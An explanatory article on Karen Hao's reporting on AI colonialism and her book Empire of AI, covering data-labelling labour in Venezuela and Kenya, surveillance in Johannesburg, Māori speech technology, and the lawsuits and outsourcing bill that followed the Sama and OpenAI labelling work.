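# Karen Hao's reporting on AI colonialism and her book Empire of AI

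## The 2022 series on AI colonialism

In April 2022, MIT Technology Review published a series on "AI colonialism" by Karen Hao, an American journalist who covered AI for the magazine from 2018 to 2022. Some academics were already using the phrase. Hao used it for the claim that AI development enriches the powerful by dispossessing communities that colonial empires had dispossessed before. The series makes this case through reporting from South Africa, Venezuela, Indonesia and New Zealand. Her 2025 book *Empire of AI* widened the argument by comparing AI companies to empires.

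### What AI systems are built from

Most of the systems in these stories rest on deep learning. A deep-learning model is a large array of numbers, and developers train it by repeatedly showing it examples, comparing its output with the right answer and adjusting the numbers slightly. The examples may be photographs, voice recordings, video or text. For many tasks, people must also supply the right answers, which is called data labelling or annotation. Self-driving software, for example, learns to recognise pedestrians from footage in which people have marked every pedestrian, frame by frame. Language models such as the ones behind ChatGPT learn mostly from unlabelled text, by predicting the next word, but people still rate their answers and tag abusive passages. All of this also requires specialised chips, run in bulk in data centres, and only a few companies can afford enough of them for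 the largest models.

The anthropologist Mary Gray and the computational social scientist Siddharth Suri named the hidden part of this labour "ghost work". It includes labelling and content moderation, in which people review a platform's posts and remove those that break its rules. Workers sometimes supply data too. The Social Science Research Council describes tasks in which people must read passages aloud into a microphone or upload selfies and pictures of their homes, without learning what the system is for.

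### Data colonialism and "decolonial AI"

Hao took the colonial comparison from scholars, and credits them. In *The Costs of Connection* (2019), Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias define data colonialism as an emerging order in which companies appropriate human life by converting it into data, so that they can keep profiting from it. One of their examples is a novelist who used an app to remind her to drink water, and so handed a function of her own body to a company's servers. They insist that there is "nothing metaphorical" about the new colonialism, but also write that it is "certainly not a new slavery". They reconcile these statements by distinguishing form from function. The violence and the setting differ from those of earlier colonialism, but the function is still to acquire resources on a large scale and extract value from them. A sceptic can answer that plenty of ordinary business has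 that function. Their argument then depends on their further claim that the appropriation is illegitimate because constant tracking, which people accept as a condition of using an app, wears away their autonomy.

Their victims include app users in rich countries, while Hao's are mostly in the Global South, the poorer countries of Africa, Latin America, Asia and Oceania, many of them former colonies. In this she is closer to Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020), in *Decolonial AI*. These three researchers, two of whom worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, examine where AI reproduces "coloniality", the patterns of power that outlast colonial rule. One example is ghost work, for which they cite an earlier report by Hao on prisoners labelling data. Another is beta-testing, or trying out unfinished systems on real people. The consultancy Cambridge Analytica, for instance, developed its election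 tools in Nigeria and Kenya, partly because data protection was weaker there than in Britain.

They propose broad remedies, asking developers to question the assumptions in their own technical work, learn from the people their systems affect, and build political communities that can contest or reverse those systems. They also acknowledge that the theory's division of the world into centres of power and peripheries can reduce real lives to "the West and the rest". They concede that ghost work brings income and flexibility as well as very low pay.

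In the series introduction, MIT Technology Review's *Artificial intelligence is creating a new colonial world order*, Hao argues that AI is impoverishing communities and countries that have no say in its development, the same ones that colonial empires impoverished. She cautions that saying the AI industry is repeating colonial violence would diminish the depth of past traumas, and she notes that the industry does not seize land as the conquistadors did or rely on mass slavery. But she believes it shares colonialism's drive to expand for profit, since more users mean more data, and an unspoken belief that some populations need less pay and less security than others. In Kimberly Adams's *Will the future of AI repeat past injustices?* (2022), Hao described this as both a legacy of colonialism and a new kind. She explained that history has made certain populations more likely to end up in certain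 jobs, and that models trained on historical data perpetuate past patterns.

### Cameras in Johannesburg

The Pulitzer Center, a nonprofit that funds reporting, supported the series and republished its four parts. Hao reported the first, *South Africa's Private Surveillance Machine Is Fueling a Digital Apartheid* (2022), with Heidi Swart, a journalist based in South Africa. It covers Vumacam, a company that rents out the feeds from its street cameras. Vumacam had put up more than 6,600 cameras, over 5,000 of them in Johannesburg. In 2019 a subscriber paid 730 rand (about $50) a month per camera. Software from a firm called iSentry trains on 100 hours of footage to learn what is normal in front of a camera, then flags anything unusual. In the control room the reporters visited, it flagged a man running, a woman texting in a hall and a woman walking too close to a car, and the operator dismissed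 all three alerts.

A second system reads number plates. Subscribers can add a plate to a shared list of wanted vehicles without first reporting a crime. The platform deletes the plate after 48 hours if no police case number has been added, but the public cannot check how thoroughly it does this. No one vets the plates on a subscriber's private list.

Hao and Swart argue that the surveillance is harmful because of who pays for it. Vumacam first placed cameras where it had customers, so they crowded the rich suburb of Rosebank and had not yet reached Soweto, the poor and mostly Black township where the activist Thami Nkosi lives. Half of South Africans lived in poverty in 2015, and 93 percent of those people were Black, so mainly white people can buy the surveillance and mainly Black people have no say in it. Michael Kwet, a visiting fellow at Yale Law School, compares the cameras to the passbooks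 that apartheid law made Black people carry in white areas. Vumacam's spokesperson, Cathryn Pearman, called such claims a deliberate attempt to mislead. She said that the system is neither capable of mass surveillance nor intended for it, and that the company does not use facial recognition.

Hao and Swart infer the racial part of their argument from income and geography. They give no count of whom the alerts single out, or of wrongful stops. Vumacam also offers little evidence that its cameras are useful. The company credits them with helping in 85 arrests in one commercial district over seven months, but does not know whether any led to a conviction. Hao and Swart have stronger evidence in an episode from 2016, when NEC XON, a supplier of facial recognition, collected the faces of students protesting against tuition fees from social media and compared them with university ID photographs.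 Jan Erasmus of NEC XON said the aim was to find out whether the protesters were students and to prevent damage to property.

Foreign firms supplied much of the equipment, and a sales engineer for the Swedish camera maker Axis told the reporters that technology from Europe and America often goes to South Africa for testing. This resembles the beta-testing that Mohamed and colleagues describe. But Vumacam is a local company serving local customers, and the inequality in this story follows divisions that apartheid created within South Africa.

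### Piece rates in Venezuela

The second part, the Pulitzer Center's *How the AI Industry Profits from Catastrophe* (2022), fits the thesis more closely. Around 2017 German carmakers, afraid of losing to Tesla and Uber, invested billions in self-driving cars and wanted labels that were at least 99 percent accurate. Specialised labelling platforms grew to meet the demand just as Venezuela's economy collapsed. Many educated Venezuelans still had internet access, but their salaries no longer bought food. By mid-2018 an estimated 200,000 Venezuelans had registered with Hive Micro and Spare5, and they made up three quarters of each platform's workforce. The American company Scale AI had first recruited in the Philippines and in Kenya (where the outsourcing company Sama also had labellers). It entered Venezuela in 2019 with its platform Remotasks.

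On such a platform, the client submits a batch of images or text, and the platform divides it into units and sets a price for each, usually a few cents. Sometimes software produces draft labels and people correct them; otherwise one person labels and another reviews. Workers are contractors paid by the unit. Their hourly income is the price per unit times the number of units accepted, divided by all the hours they put in, including unpaid time spent reading instructions, waiting for tasks and doing work that the client rejects. When thousands more people sign up for the same amount of work, everyone waits longer for tasks, so hourly income falls even if the price per unit stays the same. The platform can then lower the price too, because anyone who leaves is easy to replace.

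Scale opened its Remotasks Plus programme in early 2020 with minimum hourly wages and bonuses. A few months later it stopped paying for hours beyond 60 a week. It slashed the bonuses at the start of 2021 and closed the programme that April, leaving workers on piece rates. Many workers told the reporters that they never got their last payment; Matt Park, a senior vice president at Scale, said that the company had no record of outstanding payments. When annotators in North Africa fought a pay cut, Scale threatened to ban anyone engaging in "revolutions and protests", according to screenshots and eight workers. Park said that the new rates matched those of similar projects. Julian Posada, who studies Latin American annotators, pointed out to Hao that the platform can always move to another country in such disputes.

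Oskarina Fuentes Anaya, a Venezuelan trained as an engineer who had moved to Colombia, worked for Appen, a rival of Scale. In good weeks she made about $70. By 2022 she made only $6 to $8 in some weeks, less than the $10 minimum for a withdrawal, though a single task might pay $300 in a few hours. She kept an alarm on her computer to wake her when work appeared, and after missing a $100 task, she went for walks only on weekends. Appen once suspended her account for "dishonest answers". It admitted this was an administrative error but took months to restore the account.

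Yet Fuentes also told Hao that she had survived because of the platform, which paid about as much as her call-centre job and let her work from home while ill. Appen's chief technology officer said that the company adjusts pay to the local minimum wage, and the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Venezuelan migrants paid incredibly low wages to train generative AI algorithms* puts her income at $200 to $300 a month, against a Colombian minimum of $209. These accounts are hard to reconcile with the word "impoverishing" in Hao's introduction. Venezuela's economic collapse came first, and the evidence supports the charge that the platforms profited from it by exploiting people with no better choice.

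The evidence is good for case reporting. It includes accounts from named and anonymous workers, screenshots, training materials, access to a company chat server, and a test. Andrea Paola Hernández, the Venezuela-based reporter on the story, opened a Remotasks account, worked for two hours through a tutorial and 20 tasks priced at a penny each, and earned 11 cents. Park put the average in Venezuela at a little over 90 cents an hour. The two figures are compatible because hers comes from a beginner's first session, while Park's is an average over people who had learned the work. Her test showed that the platform could pay someone almost nothing for two hours of work, but finding out how many workers were in that position would take a survey of a representative sample or payroll data, which Scale held.

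The work may have become scarcer since then. A later news report, *Venezuelan migrants relied on clickwork to survive. Now AI is replacing them*, found that Fuentes, at 35, was still competing with thousands of others for tasks worth 5 to 25 cents.

### Drivers in Jakarta

Half of the series is about alternatives. The third part, the Pulitzer Center's *The Gig Workers Fighting Back Against the Algorithms* (2022), describes familiar pressure on workers. Gojek, Indonesia's largest ride-hailing firm, attracted motorcycle-taxi drivers with large bonuses, then phased out the bonuses as the number of drivers grew and a price war with its rival Grab began. A driver named Kejo earned 700,000 to 800,000 rupiah a day (roughly $48 to $56) through 2016, but at most 300,000 by 2022. The dispatch algorithm also demoted drivers who were inactive, even if they were ill.

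Jakarta's drivers, by contrast, already knew one another. Before the apps, they had waited for passengers together at street corners and food stalls. They kept these "base camps" going and used them to share ways of influencing the algorithm. Kejo, tired of food deliveries in the rainy season, refused every food order for a week until the app began sending him passengers. Drivers call this "account therapy", and some sell it as a service. Others used unauthorised apps that fake a phone's location, the most popular of which had more than half a million downloads. Drivers won larger changes by acting together. One group got Gojek to pass parking fees on to customers at selected malls and offices. Another threatened to strike during the 2018 Asian Games, and the transport ministry agreed to recognise motorcycle taxis, which until then had no legal status.

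Gojek's parent company replied that most drivers work part-time, that it offers health insurance and sick pay, and that its own data show satisfaction rising. Hao acknowledges that the drivers had secured little. They still lacked most legal protection, and Gojek was tightening its controls and courting some of their leaders with side jobs. The Jakarta Post's *AI worsens the burden for Indonesia's female gig workers* (2026), an opinion piece, describes drivers who are still "partners" with no minimum wage.

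Later research provides stronger evidence about the drivers' organizing than Hao's story, which centres on one collective. Rida Qadri (2023), in *Algorithmized Not Atomized*, traces what she calls "distributed solidarity" to older habits of mutual aid among the drivers, but she was also one of the article's main experts, so her work is not an independent check on it. *A typology of labour agency in the gig economy* draws on a survey of 997 Jakarta drivers and 30 interviews. It distinguishes coping from resistance and individual from collective action, and identifies obstacles that keep some workers from acting at all, which would be hard to find in a case study of one well-organized group.

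### Te Hiku Media and the Māori language

The last part, the Pulitzer Center's *A New Vision of Artificial Intelligence for the People* (2022), is about people who built their own AI. Te Hiku Media is a Māori radio station in Kaitaia, in the far north of New Zealand, run by Peter-Lucas Jones and his partner Keoni Mahelona. Colonial schools had shamed and beaten children for speaking te reo, the Māori language, and the share of Māori who spoke it fell from 90 to 12 percent within a generation. The station had decades of recordings of native speakers and wanted to transcribe them, but few people knew the language well enough to do it by hand. Software would first have to be trained on transcribed speech, which the station didn't have.

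Jones, Mahelona and their colleague Suzanne Duncan asked people to read sentences aloud instead of transcribing elders' speech. This produced the paired text and audio that a speech model needs, and learners who could not transcribe could still contribute. The team offered $5,000 to the community group that recorded the most. In ten days, some 2,500 people made about 200,000 recordings, totalling 310 hours, which the team used to adapt an open-source model from the Mozilla Foundation. The adapted model recognised te reo with 86 percent accuracy.

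Te Hiku kept control of the data throughout. It built its own hosting platform because uploading the archive to YouTube or Facebook would have given those companies rights over it, and it promised contributors they would still own their recordings. It also wrote a licence based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, which lets outside organizations use the data only if they respect Māori values, stay within what contributors consented to and pass the benefits back. In 2022 no other organization had used the licence, and nobody knew whether it was enforceable.

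The project had advantages that many Indigenous groups lack. Te reo resembles English in its alphabet and sounds, so existing tools worked on it, and the Māori are numerous enough to supply both voices and data scientists. Te Hiku also had public money. According to RNZ, New Zealand's public broadcaster, a government science fund is funding Te Hiku's language platform, Papa Reo, for seven years from 2020, a term now close to its end.

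Te Hiku launched a Māori transcription tool in 2024, according to The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future* (2025). By December 2025, its speech recognition was over 90 percent accurate, according to Something for the People's interview with Jones, *Peter-Lucas Jones* (2025). The University of Auckland's *AI tool to improve te reo Māori pronunciation gets $1m boost* (2025) reports that Te Hiku is also a partner in a pronunciation tool that won $1 million. The same RNZ release lists conditions on the use of material in a project with Te Hiku, including that nobody may rebroadcast or reuse it except as agreed. Such an agreement binds a willing partner, but it leaves open whether Te Hiku could stop a company that took the recordings without asking.

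## The Kenyan workers behind ChatGPT's safety filter

In January 2023, nine months after Hao's series, TIME published Billy Perrigo's investigation into workers in Nairobi who had read and tagged descriptions of violence, hatred and sexual abuse for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Sama, the San Francisco outsourcing company, employed them. Perrigo reviewed hundreds of pages of internal documents from the two companies, including payslips, and interviewed four of the roughly three dozen workers on the project. All four stayed anonymous because they feared for their livelihoods. Hao later reported on these workers too, and tells some of their stories in *Empire of AI*, but the TIME investigation and its figures are Perrigo's.

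### How labelled text trains a filter

GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT, had learned from hundreds of billions of words scraped from the internet, and it was prone to violent, sexist and racist remarks. Even hundreds of people would have needed decades to clean that dataset by hand, so OpenAI built a toxicity filter, a second model that detects violent, hateful or sexual text. Facebook and other social media companies had already built similar filters.

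Such a filter learns from passages that people have labelled. Suppose a worker marks a passage 1 if it describes sexual violence and 0 if it does not. The model estimates the probability, *p*, that the label is 1. Its error is usually calculated as −log *p* when the label is 1 and −log(1 − *p*) when the label is 0. If the label is 1, an estimate of 0.2 gives an error of about 1.6, while an estimate of 0.9 gives an error of about 0.1. Training adjusts the model to lower the average error over thousands of passages, until it also gives sensible scores to unlabelled text. The developers then pick a threshold and block whatever scores above it. A low threshold catches more abuse but also blocks harmless text, such as a news report about a murder.

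OpenAI confirmed that the Kenyan workers contributed to a detector it eventually built into ChatGPT to stop toxic answers before users saw them. Their work also helped OpenAI remove toxic text from training data.

The most useful labels are often the hardest to give, because the model learns from borderline passages where the boundary lies. In March 2022 a Sama worker read a story in which Batman's sidekick Robin, held captive by a villain, is raped and later begins to reciprocate. She asked OpenAI's researchers whether to label it as sexual violence, but the document that Perrigo saw contains no answer.

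The Kenyan workers' labeling helped turn a model that was hard to sell into one the public could use. OpenAI called classifying harmful material "a necessary step". The filter spared users such text only because the workers had read a great deal of it first. TIME does not report how much the labels reduced harmful output from ChatGPT, so the size of the workers' contribution remains unknown.

### What the work paid

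OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama in late 2021, worth about $200,000 in total, and began sending text that November. Sama split the workers into three teams, one each for text about sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 for each hour of work. Most of the workers were "agents", the most junior grade, with a basic salary of 21,000 Kenyan shillings ($170) a month. They received about $70 more because the material was explicit, and could earn commission for speed and accuracy. After tax, an agent took home at least $1.32 an hour, or $1.44 after exceeding every target. The senior labellers who checked the agents' work could earn up to $2 an hour.

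OpenAI's rate was six to nine times what the workers took home. Sama said that the $12.50 also covered infrastructure, benefits and team leaders' salaries. It also disputed several of the other findings.

| | TIME's findings | Sama's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 |
| Hourly pay after tax | $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 |
| Counselling | Rare and unhelpful; two workers said they were offered only group sessions | Individual and group sessions, with licensed therapists available at any time |

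A worker reading 250 passages a shift would have just over two minutes for each, compared with nearly eight minutes at 70 a shift. The passages ran from about 100 words to well over 1,000, so nobody could have read the long ones carefully at the faster pace. Sama declined to say which jobs paid close to $3.74, and its pay range may include people senior to those in Perrigo's account. Perrigo based his pay figures on payslips and several workers' accounts. His reporting on the quotas and counselling relied more on what workers told him, and the four who chose to speak to him may not be typical of the three dozen.

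All four said the work had scarred them mentally. One had recurring visions after reading a description of a man having sex with a dog in front of a child. OpenAI replied that it set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care. It said it had understood that workers could refuse any task without penalty and that Sama would limit their exposure. Both companies controlled part of what the workers went through, since OpenAI chose the texts and agreed the price, while Sama ran the office.

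Such jobs are usually defended as well paid by local standards, and Sama's pay was good compared with having no formal job. Most working Kenyans have informal jobs, while Sama offered a monthly salary with benefits. The company calls itself an "ethical AI" company and claims to have helped lift more than 50,000 people out of poverty. But the minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was then $1.52 an hour, and the lowest figure in Sama's own reply is below that. The comparison is a little unfair to Sama, because the minimum is a wage before tax. However, Sama's workers also had to spend the day reading about child abuse. Being better than informal work is a low standard for a company whose client, OpenAI, could easily have paid more. At $12.50 an hour, $200,000 buys 16,000 hours of work. Paying the workers an extra $2 an hour would have cost $32,000, and about a year later OpenAI was reportedly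 in talks with investors at a valuation of $29 billion.

### How the contract ended

In February 2022 Sama started a pilot project to collect sexual and violent images for OpenAI, apparently unrelated to ChatGPT. OpenAI paid $787.50 for the 1,400 images Sama delivered, about 56 cents each. A billing document lists some of the images as "C4", OpenAI's code for child sexual abuse. Others showed rape, bestiality or violent death. Within weeks Sama had cancelled all its work for OpenAI, eight months early.

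The companies disagree about how the illegal images got into the batch. Sama said that its agreement did not mention illegal content and that OpenAI sent instructions covering "some illegal categories" only after the work had begun. It also dismissed staff who, it said, had not put the request through the proper channels. OpenAI said that it never intended anyone to collect C4 material and blamed a miscommunication. It also said that it had not opened the images and so could not confirm what they showed. The billing document supports the claim that Sama delivered images under the C4 code, but does not establish who asked for them.

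Four Sama employees said their managers gave another reason for ending the OpenAI work, an earlier TIME investigation by Perrigo. *Inside Facebook's African Sweatshop*, published on 14 February, was about Sama workers who moderated Facebook. Three days later, Sama's chief executive, Wendy Gonzalez, messaged senior colleagues that the company would wind down the work. Both explanations could be true, as the image pilot and the bad publicity came in the same month.

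At a meeting in late February, human resources staff told the labellers that Sama no longer wanted to expose them to such content. "We replied that for us, it was a way to provide for our families," one of them told Perrigo. Some lost their jobs. Most moved to other projects and lost the $70 bonus, which had made up almost 30% of an agent's pay before commission.

Their reaction is awkward for critics who describe the work as simply harmful, because people it had hurt still wanted to keep it. But wanting to keep a job is weak evidence that its terms are fair, since a person with no better option will hold on to a bad one. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer called this kind of bargain mutually advantageous exploitation, in which both sides do better than they would without a deal, but one uses the other's weak position to take an unfair share. The description also fits the Venezuelan labellers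 in Hao's series. It suggests that the Nairobi workers needed more money, smaller quotas and better counselling. Sama's cancellation ended their exposure to the texts but gave them none of those things. If the managers' explanation was accurate, Perrigo's first investigation helped to end the jobs he described in his second.

### The moderators organize

Organizing at Sama began with the Facebook moderators, before either article was published. Africa Solutions Media Hub (2023), which gives the organizers' version, traces it to 2019, when Daniel Motaung, a South African moderator, and more than 100 colleagues formed a group called the Alliance to negotiate over pay and mental health care. By this account, Facebook and Sama ignored their demands, the group fell apart, and Motaung had to leave Kenya.

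Perrigo's February 2022 article made the dispute public. It described moderators who watched executions, rape and child abuse for as little as $1.50 an hour. Sama published a rebuttal two days later, and Facebook said it required its contractors to provide "industry-leading pay, benefits and support". The Columbia Journalism Review credits the article with leading to a lawsuit and a union vote, although the workers had already organized as the Alliance before it was published.

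In January 2023 Sama announced that it would stop all content moderation and let its $3.9 million Facebook contract lapse, cutting about 200 jobs in Nairobi. On 1 May, moderators from Sama and from Majorel, another outsourcing company, met in the city and voted to form a union. *Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT content moderators in Kenya finally unionise* (Musau, 2023) put their number at more than 150, while Nation's *Facebook, Youtube and TikTok content moderators in Kenya form labour union* reported 200, covering 14 African languages. The Communications Workers' Union of Kenya supported them, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

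The new African Content Moderators Union had about 400 members by October, its organizers told Context (*Mental trauma*, 2023). Some had joined secretly for fear of losing their jobs. One organizer, Richard Mathenge, had worked on both Facebook and ChatGPT. Context reports that he did his ChatGPT work at Majorel, but TIME names only Sama and could not establish whether OpenAI had used other companies. Sama said it applauded the union's formation.

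The union was then still trying to register, and it is unclear whether it has since succeeded. Even if it registers, under Kenya's Labour Relations Act an employer must recognise and bargain with it only once it represents a simple majority of the staff eligible to join. A majority is hard to reach because the union's members work for several companies, sometimes hide their membership and often lose their jobs. No employer is known to have recognised it. The union has also mapped the industry with Personaldata.io, a Swiss nonprofit. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, their maps trace data from 39 African countries through subcontractors, mostly in the United Arab Emirates, North America and Europe, to clients that include Meta and OpenAI.

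Hao reported on the labellers in July 2023, when she was at The Wall Street Journal. She and her colleague Deepa Seetharaman interviewed workers willing to be named, which made their accounts easier to check than those of Perrigo's anonymous sources. One was Mophat Okinyi, who said that reading sexual content for OpenAI had changed him so much that his wife left him. That month, Okinyi, Mathenge and two other former workers petitioned Kenya's National Assembly to investigate and regulate the outsourcing of harmful work. They wanted the law to treat exposure to such content as an occupational hazard.

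Okinyi later founded Techworker Community Africa. Labellers who do not moderate content also have a group, the Data Labelers Association. Its president, Joan Kinyua, appeared beside a moderators' representative in August 2025 to oppose a bill on outsourcing.

### The cases against Meta and Sama

The main lawsuits concern Facebook moderation, so they will not decide whether OpenAI owes its labellers anything. Motaung filed the first in May 2022 against Sama and Meta, Facebook's parent company. He alleges irregular pay, union-busting and inadequate mental health support. He wants compensation, the right to unionise, and the same pay and health care for outsourced moderators as Meta's own employees receive.

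About 185 moderators brought the second case in 2023, after they lost their jobs when Sama withdrew. They say the companies dismissed them for complaining about conditions and trying to organize. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, they also allege that Meta told Majorel, which took over the Facebook work, not to hire anyone from Sama. Meta has argued that it never employed the moderators and that a Kenyan court has no power over a company not based in Kenya.

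Meta has so far lost on the second point. In April 2023 a judge ruled that the employment court could hear the dismissal case and upheld an interim order suspending the redundancies. The two sides then tried mediation. Meta lost its appeal in September 2024, which cleared the way for a trial. But the courts have mainly decided where the moderators may sue, and have not yet given a final judgment on how the companies treated them. The legal fight was still going on in November 2026, when Techweez's *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (2026) reported that The Oversight Lab, a Kenyan rights organization, had made new demands for compensation.

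Moderators elsewhere have obtained money sooner. In California, Facebook agreed to pay $85 million to settle the claims of over 10,000 moderators, and a judge approved the deal in 2021, according to Context. The company admitted no wrongdoing. The settlement averages at most $8,500 per moderator. In Kenya, a separate group of 30 is seeking far more per person, 120 million shillings each or 3.6 billion in total, according to Muthoni in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*.

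The Nairobi office has exposed Meta to other claims. Two Ethiopians and a Kenyan institute accuse the company of amplifying hatred during the war in Tigray. *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026) explains that the High Court accepted their case because Facebook had a content review centre in Nairobi when they filed it. A company that moves work to a poorer country may therefore have to answer to that country's courts, which gives the industry and a government that wants the industry's jobs a reason to change the law.

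### The outsourcing bill

In November 2024, two months after Meta lost its appeal, Kenya's Senate majority leader, Aaron Cheruiyot, proposed a bill on outsourced work. The bill, reproduced in Mzalendo's *The Business Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2024* (2024), would count people who work for outsourcing companies, remotely or on site, as employees. It would also make the outsourcing company "responsible for any claim raised by an employee" about the contract of service, and bar it from arguing in its defence that someone else benefited from the work.

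Read literally, this would help workers, because Sama could no longer escape a claim by pointing to Meta, and the text does not bar workers from suing the client. But its opponents expect the courts to hold only the outsourcing company liable, which would suit Meta, whose defence is that it was never the employer. They also have political grounds for suspicion. Tech workers claim, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, that President William Ruto promised in December 2024 to change the law to protect Sama from lawsuits. Cheruiyot told Kenyans.co.ke that the trade ministry had collected the proposals from industry to make Kenya more attractive to investors while observing its labour laws.

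The bill also falls short of what the labellers asked for in 2023. It would extend the workplace safety law to outsourced staff and remote workplaces, but does not mention harmful content as a hazard.

The Senate gave the bill its third reading in August 2025. The next month, 35 tech workers asked a court to stop it, arguing that the Senate had held no public consultation. The bill nevertheless reached the National Assembly, where the majority leader, Kimani Ichung'wah, defended it in mid-2026 as an update for an age of remote work, according to allAfrica's *Parliament Proposes Law to Recognise Remote Workers* (2026). Gig workers' leaders were still demanding changes that July, Kipruto reports in *How a new bill could deny gig workers employee protections* (2026).

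By late November 2026 the bill was still not law. The six bills Ruto signed on 26 November covered pensions, breastfeeding, the environment and sexual offences, according to allAfrica. The Business Laws (Amendment) Bill he signed in December 2024 was a different bill with the same name, and dealt with banks and lenders.

### Sama since 2023

When Sama left content moderation in March 2023, it also gave up language work, which had included the OpenAI texts, and kept only image and video labelling. Meta remained a client. In early 2026, two Swedish newspapers and the journalist Naipanoi Lepapa reported that Sama's annotators had watched private recordings from Meta's smart glasses, according to BAKE's *The Oversight Lab has Lodged a Request to The ODPC* (2026). The recordings included bathroom visits, bank card details and pornography, so Sama's staff were evidently still seeing such material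 after the company withdrew from "sensitive content". In March 2026, The Oversight Lab asked Kenya's data protection regulator to investigate.

Meta then ended the contract. Sama said it had tried and failed to keep the work, and in April it announced 1,108 redundancies in Nairobi, as Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) reported. The labour-rights group Equidem, in *Mass layoffs in Kenya raise serious concerns*, accused Meta of walking away instead of correcting the harm. As in 2022, public exposure came shortly before the end of a contract, and the workers bore the consequences. The redundancies were more than five times as many as when Sama stopped moderating Facebook.

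## Empire of AI and the dispute over its figures

Hao tells Mophat Okinyi's story again in *Empire of AI*, which Penguin Press published in May 2025. In the book, she combines a history of OpenAI with reporting from Kenya, Colombia, Chile and Uruguay, and argues that AI companies behave like empires. Masley showed in *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use* (2025) that a water figure in the book was 1,000 times too high.

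### How the book came about

In February 2020, MIT Technology Review published the first major profile of OpenAI, written by Hao. She described the company becoming secretive and commercial while it still presented itself as an idealistic and transparent nonprofit. OpenAI then refused to speak to her for three years, according to *The True Threat of OpenAI* (Deck, 2025). When she was working on the book, OpenAI's communications team invited her to interview employees in San Francisco, then withdrew the invitation.

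Hao told Hendrix (2025), in *Decolonizing the Future*, that she had first planned a book about the whole AI industry as a new form of empire. She focused on OpenAI because she needed a single story for readers to follow. She did about 300 interviews with around 260 people, including more than 90 current or former OpenAI staff and about 40 people who had worked at Microsoft, Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind or Scale AI. She also drew on company memos and Slack messages. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, would not speak to her and criticised the book on social media.

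Reviewers were kinder to *Empire of AI*. Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia, called it "a corrective to tech journalism that rarely leaves Silicon Valley" in The New York Times. In 2026, after Hao had corrected the water figures, the book won the National Book Critics Circle Award for nonfiction and the New York Public Library's Helen Bernstein award for journalism.

### The comparison with empires

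In her 2022 series, Hao compared the whole AI industry to colonialism. In the book, she treats each company as a separate empire, because historical empires justified themselves by claiming to be better than their rivals, as the British did with the Dutch and the French with the British. Dessewffy's review, in *Too early to tell*, lists four features that Hao says AI companies share with historical empires.

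Hao says AI companies, like empires, take resources that are not theirs, including the writing and pictures they collect online, water, and energy. When Google proposed a data centre in Uruguay, the environment ministry kept the centre's expected water use confidential. Daniel Pena, a sociology researcher, sued and won in March 2023. The ministry then revealed that Google planned to take two million gallons (7.6 million litres) of drinking water a day, as much as 55,000 people use. Soon afterwards, during a drought, salt water ran from taps in much of the capital, Montevideo.

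They also exploited labour, and Okinyi's work is the evidence for this. He and his colleagues read text from the internet, as well as scenes that OpenAI had prompted AI models to invent so that the filter would learn from a wider range of horrors. Hendrix gives Okinyi's quota as 15,000 pieces a month, or about 680 a day over 22 working days. That is far above the 150 to 250 passages a shift in TIME's report, so the two figures may measure different things.

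Hao's third comparison is about knowledge. The companies employ many of the leading researchers and own the computers that the largest models need, so the public learns about AI largely from the businesses selling it. Science News' *Does the AI industry operate like a modern colonial empire?* recounts that OpenAI promised to share its research and later stopped sharing it.

Finally, empires claimed a civilising mission, and OpenAI says it is building AGI for the benefit of humanity. Hao recalls that when she asked the company about the Kenyan labellers in 2023, it replied that such work was necessary for that mission, and she wondered whom it counted as part of humanity.

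### Why Hao blames scale

Hao criticizes the decision to improve AI models mainly by making them bigger, not AI as such. She told Hendrix that DeepMind was already talking about AGI when OpenAI was founded, but that OpenAI turned the goal into a race. It enlarged its models, datasets and computers as aggressively as it could to stay ahead, and Google, Meta and newer companies such as Anthropic followed.

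Scale could plausibly cause the harms Hao describes. The more text a company trains on, the more it depends on a toxicity filter and the people who label examples for it. Larger models also need more chips, which turn almost all their electricity into heat, so the data centres need more cooling. In Hao's account, none of this was inevitable. Dessewffy describes it as a series of choices that became constraints once investors and competitors expected ever larger models.

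Hao's alternative is AI on the scale of Te Hiku's Māori speech model. "The only way to develop decolonial AI systems is to be local," she told Mahale in *Karen Hao on how the imperial myth of AI's inevitability* (2026). But a transcription tool for one language cannot replace a general chatbot, so anyone who wants a general chatbot must either accept the larger scale or find a smaller system that can do the same tasks.

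The explanation also fits some of her own cases badly. The Venezuelan labellers began by marking street scenes for self-driving cars, and Google filed its plans for the Chilean data centre in 2019, before OpenAI's race had properly begun. Scaling explains why companies now want so many more data centres, but they were already relying on cheap labour and on data centres that used a lot of water.

### Is it just capitalism?

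Most of Hao's list would also fit an oil company, which extracts resources, hires low-wage workers abroad, funds research and describes the result as progress. Dessewffy wonders whether the AI empire is new or only "familiar logics of digital capitalism repackaged in a more dramatic register". In his view, the industry exploits and sometimes worsens global economic inequality, but did not create it.

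Hao comes closest to answering the objection that "it's just capitalism" when she compares AI companies to the British East India Company. By her account, the company started with trade that generally suited both sides, gained economic leverage in India, turned that into political leverage, and ended up ruling much of the subcontinent with the British crown behind it. If that is right, the objection is weak, because a company can be capitalist first and imperial later. But the East India Company had an army and collected taxes, and no AI company does either. Dessewffy finds the parallel sketchy. It is most useful as a prediction that, if Hao is right, AI companies will increasingly be able to change the rules that bind them.

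Hao is less convincing on pay. She told Hendrix that there is only a "purely ideological" reason why OpenAI's researchers get million-dollar packages and Okinyi got about $2 an hour. An economist would say that few people can do the researchers' job and rival companies bid for them, whereas many Kenyans could do Okinyi's and had few other offers. This accounts for the gap without any belief in superiority, though it does not make his pay fair.

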